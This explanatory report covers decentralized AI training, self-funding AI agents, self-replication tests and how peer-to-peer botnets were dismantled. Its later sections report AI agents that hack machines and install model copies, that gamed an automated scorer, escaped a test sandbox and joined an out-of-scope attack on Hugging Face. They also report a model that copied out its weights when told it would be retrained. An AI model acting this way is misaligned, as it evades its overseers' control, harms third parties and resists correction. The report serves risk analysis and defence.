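The largest decentralized runs have used only about a thousandth of the computing that xAI used for Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The next table compares four prominent runs, with computing measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic steps. The figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B assume six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, a common rule of thumb.

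| Model | Organization | Parameters | Computing (FLOP) | Who could have stopped the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Prime Intellect, by removing approved participants |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | about 3 × 10²³ | Nous Research, by removing approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | about 5 × 10²³ | Whoever ran the validator, or Cloudflare |
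| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10²² | Pluralis Research |

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts the trends will last. It thinks slow internet connections can be overcome, because participants can compress their updates and exchange them less often, but that gathering enough chips will be harder. Judging by the size of Folding@home and Bitcoin, it thinks the largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and it doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

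Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI announced in March 2026, is about as good as the models that big companies released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size scored 65.6%. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in *ImportAI 449* that it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looked a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

More ambitious projects have followed. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration in which four machines connected over the internet trained a 176-billion-parameter model, though this was far short of a full training run. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the network that produced Covenant-72B was planning a trillion-parameter model.

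Big companies may also spread their training over many places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, which would relieve the strain on local electricity supplies. If one company controlled such a run, it would be distributed but not decentralized.

### Who could have stopped the largest runs?

Covenant-72B came closest to letting anyone take part. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, about 17 of them in a typical round. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are data-centre hardware, so people could not join with home computers. Participants also depended on central services. A program called a validator scored each participant's work and chose whose updates to use, and participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet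 company. Whoever ran the validator could have refused every update, and Cloudflare could have closed the accounts, although the participants might have moved to another storage company.

The validator also checked whether each update improved the model on a sample of text, and it kept any one update from having an outsized effect. These checks would have blocked crude sabotage by an outsider, but they relied on a central program that could itself have halted the run. Long's worry about perfect checking applies more fully to a system whose participants can verify each other's work without a validator.

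Every participant held the whole model, and Covenant AI published the weights. The training was therefore fairly easy to stop, but the finished model is impossible to recall.

Pluralis-8B is closer to Long's design, since each contributor's machine held only one of seven pieces of the model. Between May and June 2026, 330 contributor machines took part, most with consumer graphics cards. Pluralis could still have ended the run in several ways. It alone operated the first and last pieces, without which the model could not process text. Only its machines combined the updates from different hosts. It also issued the credentials that let contributors connect, which expired unless Pluralis renewed them. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized", though they hope to remove the need for a central organizer.

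They also write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. This was true of the contributors, but Pluralis's machines together held the entire model. Pluralis kept four of its own machines on each of the five middle pieces and ran the other two.

Prime Intellect and Nous Research kept lists of approved participants for the runs in the table, so each could presumably have removed everyone from its own list. Prime Intellect later coordinated more than 800 machines for INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing model through practice on problems. It trained INTELLECT-3 centrally, and by October 2026 it was also selling computing as an ordinary company does. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 AI agents rewrote one of the company's products using its own model service and sandboxes, both of which Prime Intellect could switch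 off.

A dispute in April 2026 raised doubts about who controls these networks. Covenant AI had trained its model on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays tokens for AI work and is divided into sections called subnets. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, quit the network and called it "decentralization theatre". Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off token payments to Covenant AI's subnets and of controlling the three-person group that approves changes to the network. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments. He had sold some of the subnets' tokens, which affected their payments, but he said any holder could do the same. He did not respond to the claim about the three-person group.

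If Dare was right, Bittensor had something close to an operator, but even if Steeves was right, a large investor could reduce the payments that keep a project going without anyone's permission. The subnet continued after Covenant AI, the network's most prominent builder, left. Renamed Teutonic, it produced a model with 10 billion parameters, which Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes as the product of an open competition.

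### Would decentralization make AI safer overall?

Long argues that Protocol Learning would reduce the total risk from AI despite the No-Off Problem. He has a stake in the answer. He writes in *A Third Path* (2025) that he founded Pluralis to build such systems and that it had raised $7.6 million from investors. His arguments still deserve attention, particularly his comparison of pooled models with the open-weight models that people already release.

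Long expects transparency to be one of the benefits of Protocol Learning. Companies keep their training data and methods secret, so users cannot tell whether someone has planted harmful behaviour in a model. In Protocol Learning everyone would know the data and methods, and Long believes this would remove the danger entirely. Pluralis trained its model on a public collection of text and published the run's progress on a website. But knowing the data and methods does not tell people how the model will behave, since harmful behaviour can emerge without anyone intending it. Outside researchers would also have a harder time looking for such behaviour than they do with an open-weight model, because they could question a pooled model but could not obtain and examine its weights.

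Long also expects Protocol Learning to make power less concentrated. His example is AI tutors, which could shape what a generation of students believes if a few companies controlled them all. Smaller countries and individuals could instead own part of a leading model and have some say in its design. However, ownership would depend on how much computing each participant supplied, and Long accepts that those with more would have more influence. He also notes that owners of big data centres could join. Nothing in the proposal would stop the largest technology companies from buying a controlling share.

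His third argument is that companies would have less reason to race each other, because a shared model could draw on more computing than any of them has alone. But for now, by Epoch AI's figures, pooled models have a thousandth of the frontier's computing, so no frontier company has a reason to give up its own model and join one. Pluralis's stated aim is to exceed the frontier, so in the meantime it is another competitor.

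Governance researchers object mainly that decentralized training would weaken oversight. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large data centres are an attractive target for AI regulation because they are easy to detect and belong to a few organizations. Training spread over many small sites would be harder to regulate this way. Epoch AI similarly concludes that rules aimed at big data centres can affect only models too large for decentralized projects to train. That size threshold is low today, but it rises with each larger decentralized run, whatever legal duties governments place on the companies they can find.

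Long's argument is strongest on misuse. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, but no single participant could do this to a pooled model, because many owners would have to agree to the change. Those owners might still agree to something harmful, especially if it paid well. Even so, a pooled model offers a better chance of control, and even of a permanent shutdown, than an open-weight release does. The drawback is that a few people could no longer stop it within minutes, as they can when a model runs on one company's servers. The benefits Long expects in return depend on the pool becoming large enough to compete.

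## Could AI agents outlast shutdown by paying for their own copies?

AI agents probably can't outlast shutdown by paying for their own copies yet, although some of the obstacles are quickly becoming easier to overcome. In tests published in May 2026, AI models broke into poorly defended computers and installed working copies of an AI model there. There is much less evidence that an agent could honestly earn enough to rent computers. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, but the models kept running on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could stop them.

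### What makes an agent self-sovereign

A self-sovereign agent is an AI agent that holds its own funds and keeps running without a human sponsor. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give it four defining properties. It works without real-time human supervision (operational independence). It earns enough to pay its own running costs (resource autonomy). It can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down (persistence). It adjusts its methods when conditions change (adaptive capability). They assume that a developer sets the agent's goal, such as making money, and that the agent is not conscious.

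An agent can have some of these properties and lack others, so Qu and colleagues describe four levels:

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts and computers | The sponsor ends the process or cancels the credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and cover its own costs | Its host closes the machine or account, however much money the agent has |
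| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on new machines and pass on its keys and memory | Defenders remove copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own code and methods | The same as level 3, but the agent adapts to each countermeasure |

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had built a level 4 agent as of April 2026. Costanza pays its hosts but cannot copy itself. Spore.fun's agents did reproduce, but on servers that would stop running unpopular ones.

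How easily someone could stop a level 3 agent depends on what it copies. If the copies buy their model's output from a company, that company can cut off every copy it recognizes at the same time. Copies that include an open-weight model don't depend on such a company, but they need much more expensive machines.

Cutting off the agent's money may be another way to stop it. If all the copies share a wallet with their developer, the developer can withdraw the funds they need to keep running. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer can't do this, even if the copies send back a share of their profits. Qu and colleagues expect the first arrangements to be ones that pay the developer, so the earliest agents of this kind would probably make payments that could be traced to a person.

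### Can an agent earn its keep?

To reach level 2, an agent's expected revenue must at least equal its operating cost over some period, such as a week. Qu and colleagues write the condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is expected revenue and the costs are, in order, running the model, paying for outside tools, renting computers and storage, transaction fees, and work wasted on failures.

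Renting a machine is by itself a considerable expense for an agent that runs its own model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter model on a machine that costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would cover the rent at the low end of the range but not the high end, and one week's earnings don't show that the income would last.

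Freelance work looked harder. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that uses real freelance projects, an agent called Manus succeeded on 2.5% of projects. At that rate, a $200 job brings in an average of $5 per attempt, so the agent would make a profit only if each attempt cost less than $5. Agents have improved a great deal since then and become cheaper to run, so the 2025 figure is probably too pessimistic now. But an agent can get better at a job and still lose money on it, and Qu and colleagues point out that benchmarks rarely measure income and costs together.

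An agent that breaks even could keep itself running, but it would need a surplus to pay for copies. Those copies may then compete with it for the same customers. A hundred agents writing blog posts for the same readers would probably not earn a hundred times as much as one.

Crime could make it easier for an agent to pay for its copies. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue may drift into spam or fraud because these pay better, even if its developer did not intend this. An agent that broke into other people's computers would not have to rent any.

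### When copying outruns removal

Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence is that copying outpaces removal on average. A small group that meets this condition can still die out through bad luck. A birth-and-death process, a standard mathematical model of populations, gives the probability of extinction.

Suppose each copy starts 0.12 new copies a day on average, and defenders remove each copy at a rate of 0.10 a day. Let *q* be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The first thing to happen to the copy is either a removal, with probability 0.10 ÷ 0.22, or a successful copying, with probability 0.12 ÷ 0.22. After a copying there are two lineages, and both have to die out. So

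*q* = (0.10 + 0.12 × *q*²) ÷ 0.22

The relevant solution is *q* = 0.10 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.83, so a lone copy's lineage will probably die out even though copying is faster than removal. With 20 copies, the chance that all 20 lineages die out is only about 0.03. Defenders therefore have a much better chance of removing every copy if they act while there are few.

If copies are lost faster than new ones are made, extinction is certain but slow. For a group of 1,000 copies, there is a 50% chance that the last one will be gone within about nine months, and a 5% chance that some will still be running after 13 months.

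These rates are illustrative, and the model assumes that defenders remove copies one at a time. In practice, a cloud company might close many accounts at once. Copies that grow by 2% a day, as in the first example, need 115 days to multiply tenfold. A sweep that removed nine tenths of them every three months would therefore shrink the group, even if copying outpaced removal on all the other days.

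A shortage of paid work would also help defenders. If the available income could support only 20 copies, a group of 20 would be certain to die out eventually at the original rates, after about two years on average.

### How well can models copy themselves?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test called RepliBench in 2025. It covers the skills that copying requires: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights (its parameters), setting them up on a new machine and keeping them running there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solved more than half the tasks in 15 of the 20 groups when given ten tries at each task. But RepliBench scored these skills separately and did not test whether a model could carry out the whole sequence.

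AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked a simplified form of self-replication across several generations of models. Air and colleagues cite an increase in the success rate from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research then tested the whole sequence. Each run used two connected computers. One held the agent and a model's weights, and the other ran a website with a single deliberate security flaw. The researchers instructed the agent to break into the second computer, copy the model and the agent software onto it, and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

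| Model | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% |

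These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times, and its success rate falls to 15% if those runs count as failures.

The Qwen models copied their own weights, which anyone can download. The Claude and GPT models run on company servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures its skill at installing a model on a computer it has broken into. To escape, it would also have to get its own weights out of a company's systems.

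Breaking into the target was easier than making a working copy. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Newer models improved mainly at moving a large model and getting it to run.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single instruction. It spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. In repeated laboratory trials, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Multiplying these rates gives about one chance in 1,000 of completing all three steps without a retry.

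Real targets would be harder, because the test machines had no defensive software, the agent knew their addresses, and each machine had a graphics chip able to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable machines with such chips.

An agent that could find suitable machines to break into would not have to reproduce often. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed each copy after ten days, the agent could persist if each copy made more than one new copy in that time on average. Owners might notice sooner that somebody else was using an expensive chip, in which case the copies would have to reproduce faster.

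### Would they copy themselves without instructions?

The agents in these tests made copies because they were instructed to. According to Air and colleagues, AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Other researchers have provoked attempts under particular conditions. In one experiment, they trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

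METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the agents that AI companies were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very robust. It expected this to change as capabilities improved.

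Meanwhile, AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously. A 2024 revision made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from that set of thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Both companies had downgraded replication by the time the success rates in the table rose.

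### The agents that escaped in 2026

During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with some of its usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software store and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked so they could cheat.

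The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They left a small program there that fetched instructions and sent back results. OpenAI's chronology describes stolen passwords and data, but no copy of a model running outside the company. The agents still needed OpenAI's computers to run, even though they could get into other people's.

The attack ended before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the runs had finished by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity dropped. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the last action to 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system and reported no evidence of tampering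 with the public models on its platform.

OpenAI received an alert about agents misusing its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. It stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all jobs using that family of research models and locked away the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down another version, which had seen little use. Even with full authority over its own machines, OpenAI needed more than a week to reach every copy. According to Axios, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

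Ending the agents' runs did not remove the files they had left behind or any habits the model had learned in training. OpenAI took the software store offline on 5 July because of earlier misuse, and rebuilding it also erased the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages in the store. OpenAI notes that these agents had trained while the earlier message board existed, so they may have learned the habit then. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access.

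The agents did not behave as though they were trying to survive. Wijk and colleagues describe some that ran experiments likely to wreck their own runs because the results would help others. Some set up automatic triggers to send information to the message board after their own runs had ended. So a group's work can continue through shared storage even if none of its members tries to stay running.

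Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent did what it was asked to do and found a way to cheat. Wijk and colleagues' findings largely support his view of the motive, although they also found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and joined anyway. The incident is weak evidence that agents want to escape, but it shows that they can get out of a test environment while pursuing another goal.

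Other escapes in 2026 were smaller. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate pre-release model that left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, after which OpenAI paused it. Air and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also got out of a sandbox, but without transferring any weights. OpenAI could stop its escaped models, including the one in September, because it controlled the computers. Nobody would have that control if an agent ran an open-weight model on machines it had rented from several companies.

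### The case for doubt

Banks and many cloud companies ask who their customers are, so an agent without a legal identity should struggle to rent computers. Qu and colleagues counter that a cryptocurrency wallet requires no identity and that some cloud and model suppliers accept cryptocurrency. Allen and colleagues observe that cryptocurrency is still little used for payments, which suggests that few suppliers accept it. Those that do can also close accounts they find suspicious.

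Qu and colleagues reply more broadly that central control affects the "prevalence, not existence" of these agents. The birth-and-death calculation gives a reason to doubt this. Identity checks slow copying, and account closures speed up removal. No single measure has to be perfect, because the group is certain to die out once removal is even slightly faster than copying. Enough of these measures together could therefore affect whether such agents exist at all, but they would have to apply wherever the agents could find hosts.

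Qu and colleagues concede that most agents cannot yet support themselves, but argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field or only some of the time. This argument is reasonable for one agent with savings, but weaker for a large group of agents that all do the same work, because a change to a platform's rules could make them all run out of money.

Qu and colleagues also accept that agents are unreliable over long periods. Small mistakes build up, and an agent that rewrites its own code may break something that worked. They suggest that an agent could test each change and reverse the ones that fail. Testing would catch obvious faults, but a fault that appeared only weeks later could by then have spread to every copy.

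A self-copying agent is easier to detect on stolen computers than on rented ones. Air and colleagues list several warning signs of a break-in by such an agent, including the transfer of about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model and sudden heavy use of graphics chips. They add that AI companies produce the same signs every day, and that each copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes to set up. An agent that rented its computers would give defenders less to notice because it would look like any other customer.

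It is also unclear why a developer would give up control of a profitable agent. Qu and colleagues think some would do so to protect their income in case a platform might ban the agent, while others would release one as an experiment or to cause harm. Interviews by Hu and colleagues partly support this, since some builders already see the lack of human control as an attraction. But developers seeking profit would mostly want an agent that still pays them, and they could then be found and prosecuted.

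Finally, Qu and colleagues argue that even a few such agents could matter, because early malware and botnets also looked marginal and went on to have lasting effects. A handful of agents could do serious damage, but defenders also have the best chance of eliminating them while there are only a few, provided that they notice the agents in time.

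## How have botnets without a central server been taken down?

Police and security companies have usually taken down botnets without a central server by joining them. Infected machines learn from other machines in the network which ones to contact, so defenders can pose as one of those machines and supply false contacts until the infected machines lose contact with the criminals. In August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike used this method to cut off more than 15,000 machines from Sality, a botnet active since 2003. The method would probably work on some decentralized AI systems but not on others, because an AI agent with its own copy of a model can keep running without orders.

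### When there is a server to seize

In the simplest botnets, every infected machine gets its orders from a command server. Rustock, which sent billions of spam e-mails a day, worked this way. In March 2011 Microsoft obtained a US court order and, with the help of federal marshals, removed Rustock's servers from hosting companies in several American cities. The spam stopped almost immediately, although about a million computers were still infected. Grum, another spam botnet, had servers in several countries. When hosts in the Netherlands and Panama disconnected some of them in July 2012, the operators started new ones in Ukraine. Researchers persuaded the companies there to disconnect those too, and the takedown took only days.

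Seizing servers still works against very large botnets. Daily Security Review's *Dutch Police Seize 200+ Servers in 17-Million-Device Botnet Takedown* (2026) describes a case with about 85,000 infected devices per seized server. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure of four botnets made up of more than three million hijacked routers, cameras and similar devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026). Criminals continue to use central servers despite these takedowns. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) counted 14,952 of them in six months, down 30%.

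Defenders have the advantage here because they need to find only one link to disrupt an operation (Raghuprasad, 2026, *The challenge of defending against bulletproof dead drops on public blockchains*). Some criminals responded with malware that calculates a new set of web addresses on a schedule, so that seizing yesterday's address achieves little. Defenders studied the malware, calculated the future addresses themselves and took control of them first. Other criminals got rid of the central server.

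### How infected machines pass on orders

In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected machines pass orders directly to one another. In an *Application for a Search Warrant* of April 2017, the FBI agent Elliott Peterson described how this worked in Kelihos, a botnet that sent spam and stole passwords. About 10% of its machines had public internet addresses, so other machines could contact them. The rest were behind devices such as home Wi-Fi routers and had to start every connection themselves. They regularly contacted a public machine to exchange orders and lists of other infected machines. Each list could hold up to 3,000 addresses.

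Because of these lists, seizing individual machines does little to disable a botnet. Suppose a botnet has 10,000 public machines, and each of its non-public machines has a list of 3,000 of them, picked at random. If the police seized 9,900 of the public machines, each list would still include about 30 of the remaining 100. A machine needs only one working contact to get new addresses, so the network could repair itself.

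Kelihos machines that lost all their contacts would also download a fresh list from a few websites whose addresses were written into the malware. Peterson identified at least three of these sites, which the botnet's administrators called "Golden Parachute Domains". The sites made Kelihos harder to break up, but they were also a weakness, because a court could order the companies that register web addresses to hand them over.

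Defenders who join a botnet can't necessarily give it orders. Sality's machines accepted new software only if it carried the operator's digital signature, which nobody could forge without the operator's secret key, so CrowdStrike could not instruct them to delete the malware. But the machines did not check who their contacts were, which gave CrowdStrike another way to disrupt the botnet.

### The takedown of Sality

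Sality began as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied them or shared a drive. Its operator later used the infected computers to build two separate peer-to-peer networks, mainly to install other malware. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports that for eight years this malware was mostly EggJagger, which replaces any cryptocurrency address the user copies with one of the operator's. CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger stole at least $150,000. The operator could also repurpose the botnet at short notice. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the infected computers flooded a Ukrainian web forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv.

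Sality had once been much larger. Europol, the European Union's police agency, put its peak at up to one million machines, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). Europol also linked 11 million internet addresses to Sality. One computer can have many addresses over the years, so some news reports were wrong to call these 11 million devices. Both figures describe the botnet's past reach, as CircleID points out. If the peak is comparable with CrowdStrike's 15,000, Sality had already lost more than 98% of its machines, presumably because owners ran antivirus software or replaced old computers. For years it had lost machines faster than it infected new ones, but it had not died out.

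Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls in the last weeks before the operation. Investigators had used the same general method on other botnets in 2014 and 2017, but the partners had to work out the details of Sality's protocol from the malware itself. CrowdStrike's Tillmann Werner told Reuters that the operation was the most complex botnet takeover the company had carried out, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

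The operation took place on 31 August 2026. Every 40 minutes, each infected machine checked whether the public machines on its list, called super peers, were still online. It raised the reputation of those that answered and eventually deleted those that did not. CrowdStrike interfered with these checks so that infected machines deleted the genuine super peers, then filled the gaps in their lists with its own computers. Redirecting infected machines to defenders' computers is called sinkholing. CrowdStrike started with the super peers because they held the network together. Most of the other machines were behind firewalls and could not be contacted directly, so CrowdStrike waited for them to contact a sinkhole and then emptied their lists.

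Sality also depended on ordinary websites, from which its machines downloaded some of their malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that the FBI and an investigative arm of the Defense Department helped seize web domains in the United States. Police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against other domains in Europe. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, worked with internet providers to find and warn the owners of infected machines, who typically did not know their computers were part of a botnet.

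### What remained on the machines

CrowdStrike's operation cut communications but did not remove the malware from infected computers. The malware kept running, so EggJagger could presumably go on replacing cryptocurrency addresses without new orders. Sality's original virus also spreads without help from its operator and may still infect new files.

CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* reports CrowdStrike's view that the operation left the botnet irrecoverable. That may be right for the machines it reached, if somebody keeps the sinkholes running until owners have removed the malware. However, the authorities announced no arrests and did not name the operator, who CrowdStrike believes is in the Bashkortostan region of Russia. The takedown had good reach, but its permanence depends partly on whether the operator tries to rebuild, which The Record notes is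 unclear.

### Who may change a stranger's computer?

Sinkholing a peer-to-peer botnet means altering data on other people's computers, usually without asking the owners. In its announcement about Sality, the Justice Department mentioned domain seizures but no warrant or statute for changing the peer lists. It was more open about the 2017 Kelihos operation.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Dismantle Kelihos Botnet*, the government obtained civil and criminal court orders, including a warrant under the recently amended Rule 41 of criminal procedure. The amendment allowed a single judge to authorize remote searches of hacked computers in many court districts. Without it, the FBI might have needed a separate warrant for each district with an infected computer.

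The warrant that Peterson obtained on 29 November 2017 allowed the FBI and its private partners, for 14 days, to send infected computers a new contact list, a command to report to a sinkhole, and a filter that blocked the botnet's public machines. They could also record the computers' internet addresses so that providers could warn the owners, but they could not read files or cut anyone off from the internet.

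The warrant also covered only conduct within the United States, where Peterson estimated that 5 to 10% of the infected machines were located. The FBI relied on foreign partners for the rest. After the first application in April, the FBI went back to the court in June, July, September and November, according to documents from the U.S. Department of Justice (2017). Defenders had taken over the network within days, but they still needed the court's permission to keep control of it almost eight months later.

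### Did earlier botnets come back?

| Botnet | Infected machines | What ended it | Operators arrested? | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus (2014) | 500,000 to 1 million | False contact lists | No | Yes, within weeks, but much smaller |
| Kelihos (2017) | 25,000 to 100,000 | False contact lists | Yes | Not after the arrest, though earlier versions had |
| Snake (2023) | Hundreds | FBI commands that the malware obeyed | No | The group used other malware |
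| Mozi (2023) | Hundreds of thousands | A signed kill command | Reportedly | Not as a network |
| Sality (2026) | More than 15,000 | False contact lists | No | Too early to tell |

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords, and the FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The law firm Hunton (2014) reports that about a quarter of its victims were in the United States. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) reports that the takedown began on 30 May under a temporary restraining order, after months of technical and legal preparation. In July researchers found a new version that had gone back from a peer-to-peer network to central servers. The botnet never regained its former size. Evgeniy Bogachev, whom prosecutors accused of running it, remained free in Russia.

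Kelihos is the clearest evidence that arrests matter. Its operator, Peter Levashov, ran an earlier botnet, Storm, until September 2008. US prosecutors charged him in 2009 but could not catch him, and by about 2010 he was running Kelihos. Security companies took down versions of it in 2011 and 2012, and each time a new one appeared. In April 2017 Spanish police arrested him in Barcelona. At about the same time, defenders took over 100% of the peer-to-peer network, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Kelihos.E Botnet*. Levashov pleaded guilty in 2018, and Kelihos did not come back.

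Snake was a spying tool of the FSB, Russia's security service. Some infected computers relayed traffic from others to hide its destination, according to Nordot. After investigating Snake for about a decade, the FBI built a program called PERSEUS, which sent commands that made the malware overwrite itself, SC Media reports. Unlike sinkholing, this disabled the malware on the victims' computers. The FBI had a court's permission, as it did for Kelihos. The FSB unit behind Snake has since used other malware.

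Mozi, a botnet without a central server, infected home routers and cameras. Its activity collapsed in August 2023, and researchers at the security company ESET found that someone had sent its devices an update that shut the malware down. The update carried a valid signature, so the sender had the operators' secret key, which served as something close to an off switch. ESET suspected that the sender was either Mozi's creators or the Chinese police, who had reportedly arrested the creators two years earlier. Parts of the malware survived, and in 2024 another botnet, Androxgh0st, was found using Mozi's methods of infecting devices.

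In all these cases, defenders found a flaw in the network or someone used the botnet's own command system. The record probably makes these methods look more reliable than they are, because agencies and companies publicize their successes more than their failures, and CrowdStrike sells security services.

### Malware that gets its instructions from a blockchain

Some criminals now use public blockchains to tell infected machines where to find their command server. Raghuprasad of Cisco Talos, the technology company Cisco's security research group, describes malware that reads this information from Bitcoin transactions, smart contracts and other blockchain records. The police can seize a web domain, but they can't remove an entry from a blockchain. Reading the entry is free and creates no transaction.

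*DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) reported in October 2025 that North Korean hackers were using EtherHiding to deliver malware and steal cryptocurrency. Google's security researchers had not seen a state-backed group use it before. By 2026 the security company Netskope had described eight unrelated malware families that used it, on three kinds of blockchain.

The blockchain usually replaces only one part of the botnet. For example, AhnLab's *Etherhide Technique Using Blockchain as C&C Infrastructure* describes a botnet called Smargaft that keeps the address of its command server in a smart contract. The server is an ordinary computer that a hosting company can disconnect. The operator can then start another server and update the contract. Grum's operators made a similar move to Ukraine, but switching servers is easier with a contract because every infected machine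 will find the new address by itself. Defenders can't redirect those machines to a sinkhole by seizing the contract, since only the operator's key can change it.

But defenders can read the contract too. Even if the address is encrypted, the malware must be able to decode it, so an analyst with a copy of the malware can usually do the same. Each time the operator announces a new server, defenders can learn where it is and ask its host to disconnect it. This could continue for a long time, with the operator paying for new servers and the machines losing contact for a while after each takedown.

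The infected machine also needs a way to read the blockchain. In campaigns studied by the security company Stormshield, it used legitimate companies that run blockchain computers for paying customers. Those companies could refuse requests for a contract they know to be malicious, although a botnet operator might find another company that didn't. Raghuprasad advises organizations to watch for unusual blockchain requests from their computers and to examine the machines' memory, because lists of forbidden web addresses no longer catch this traffic. An office whose staff have no reason to use a blockchain could block such requests altogether.

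### How far the comparison with AI goes

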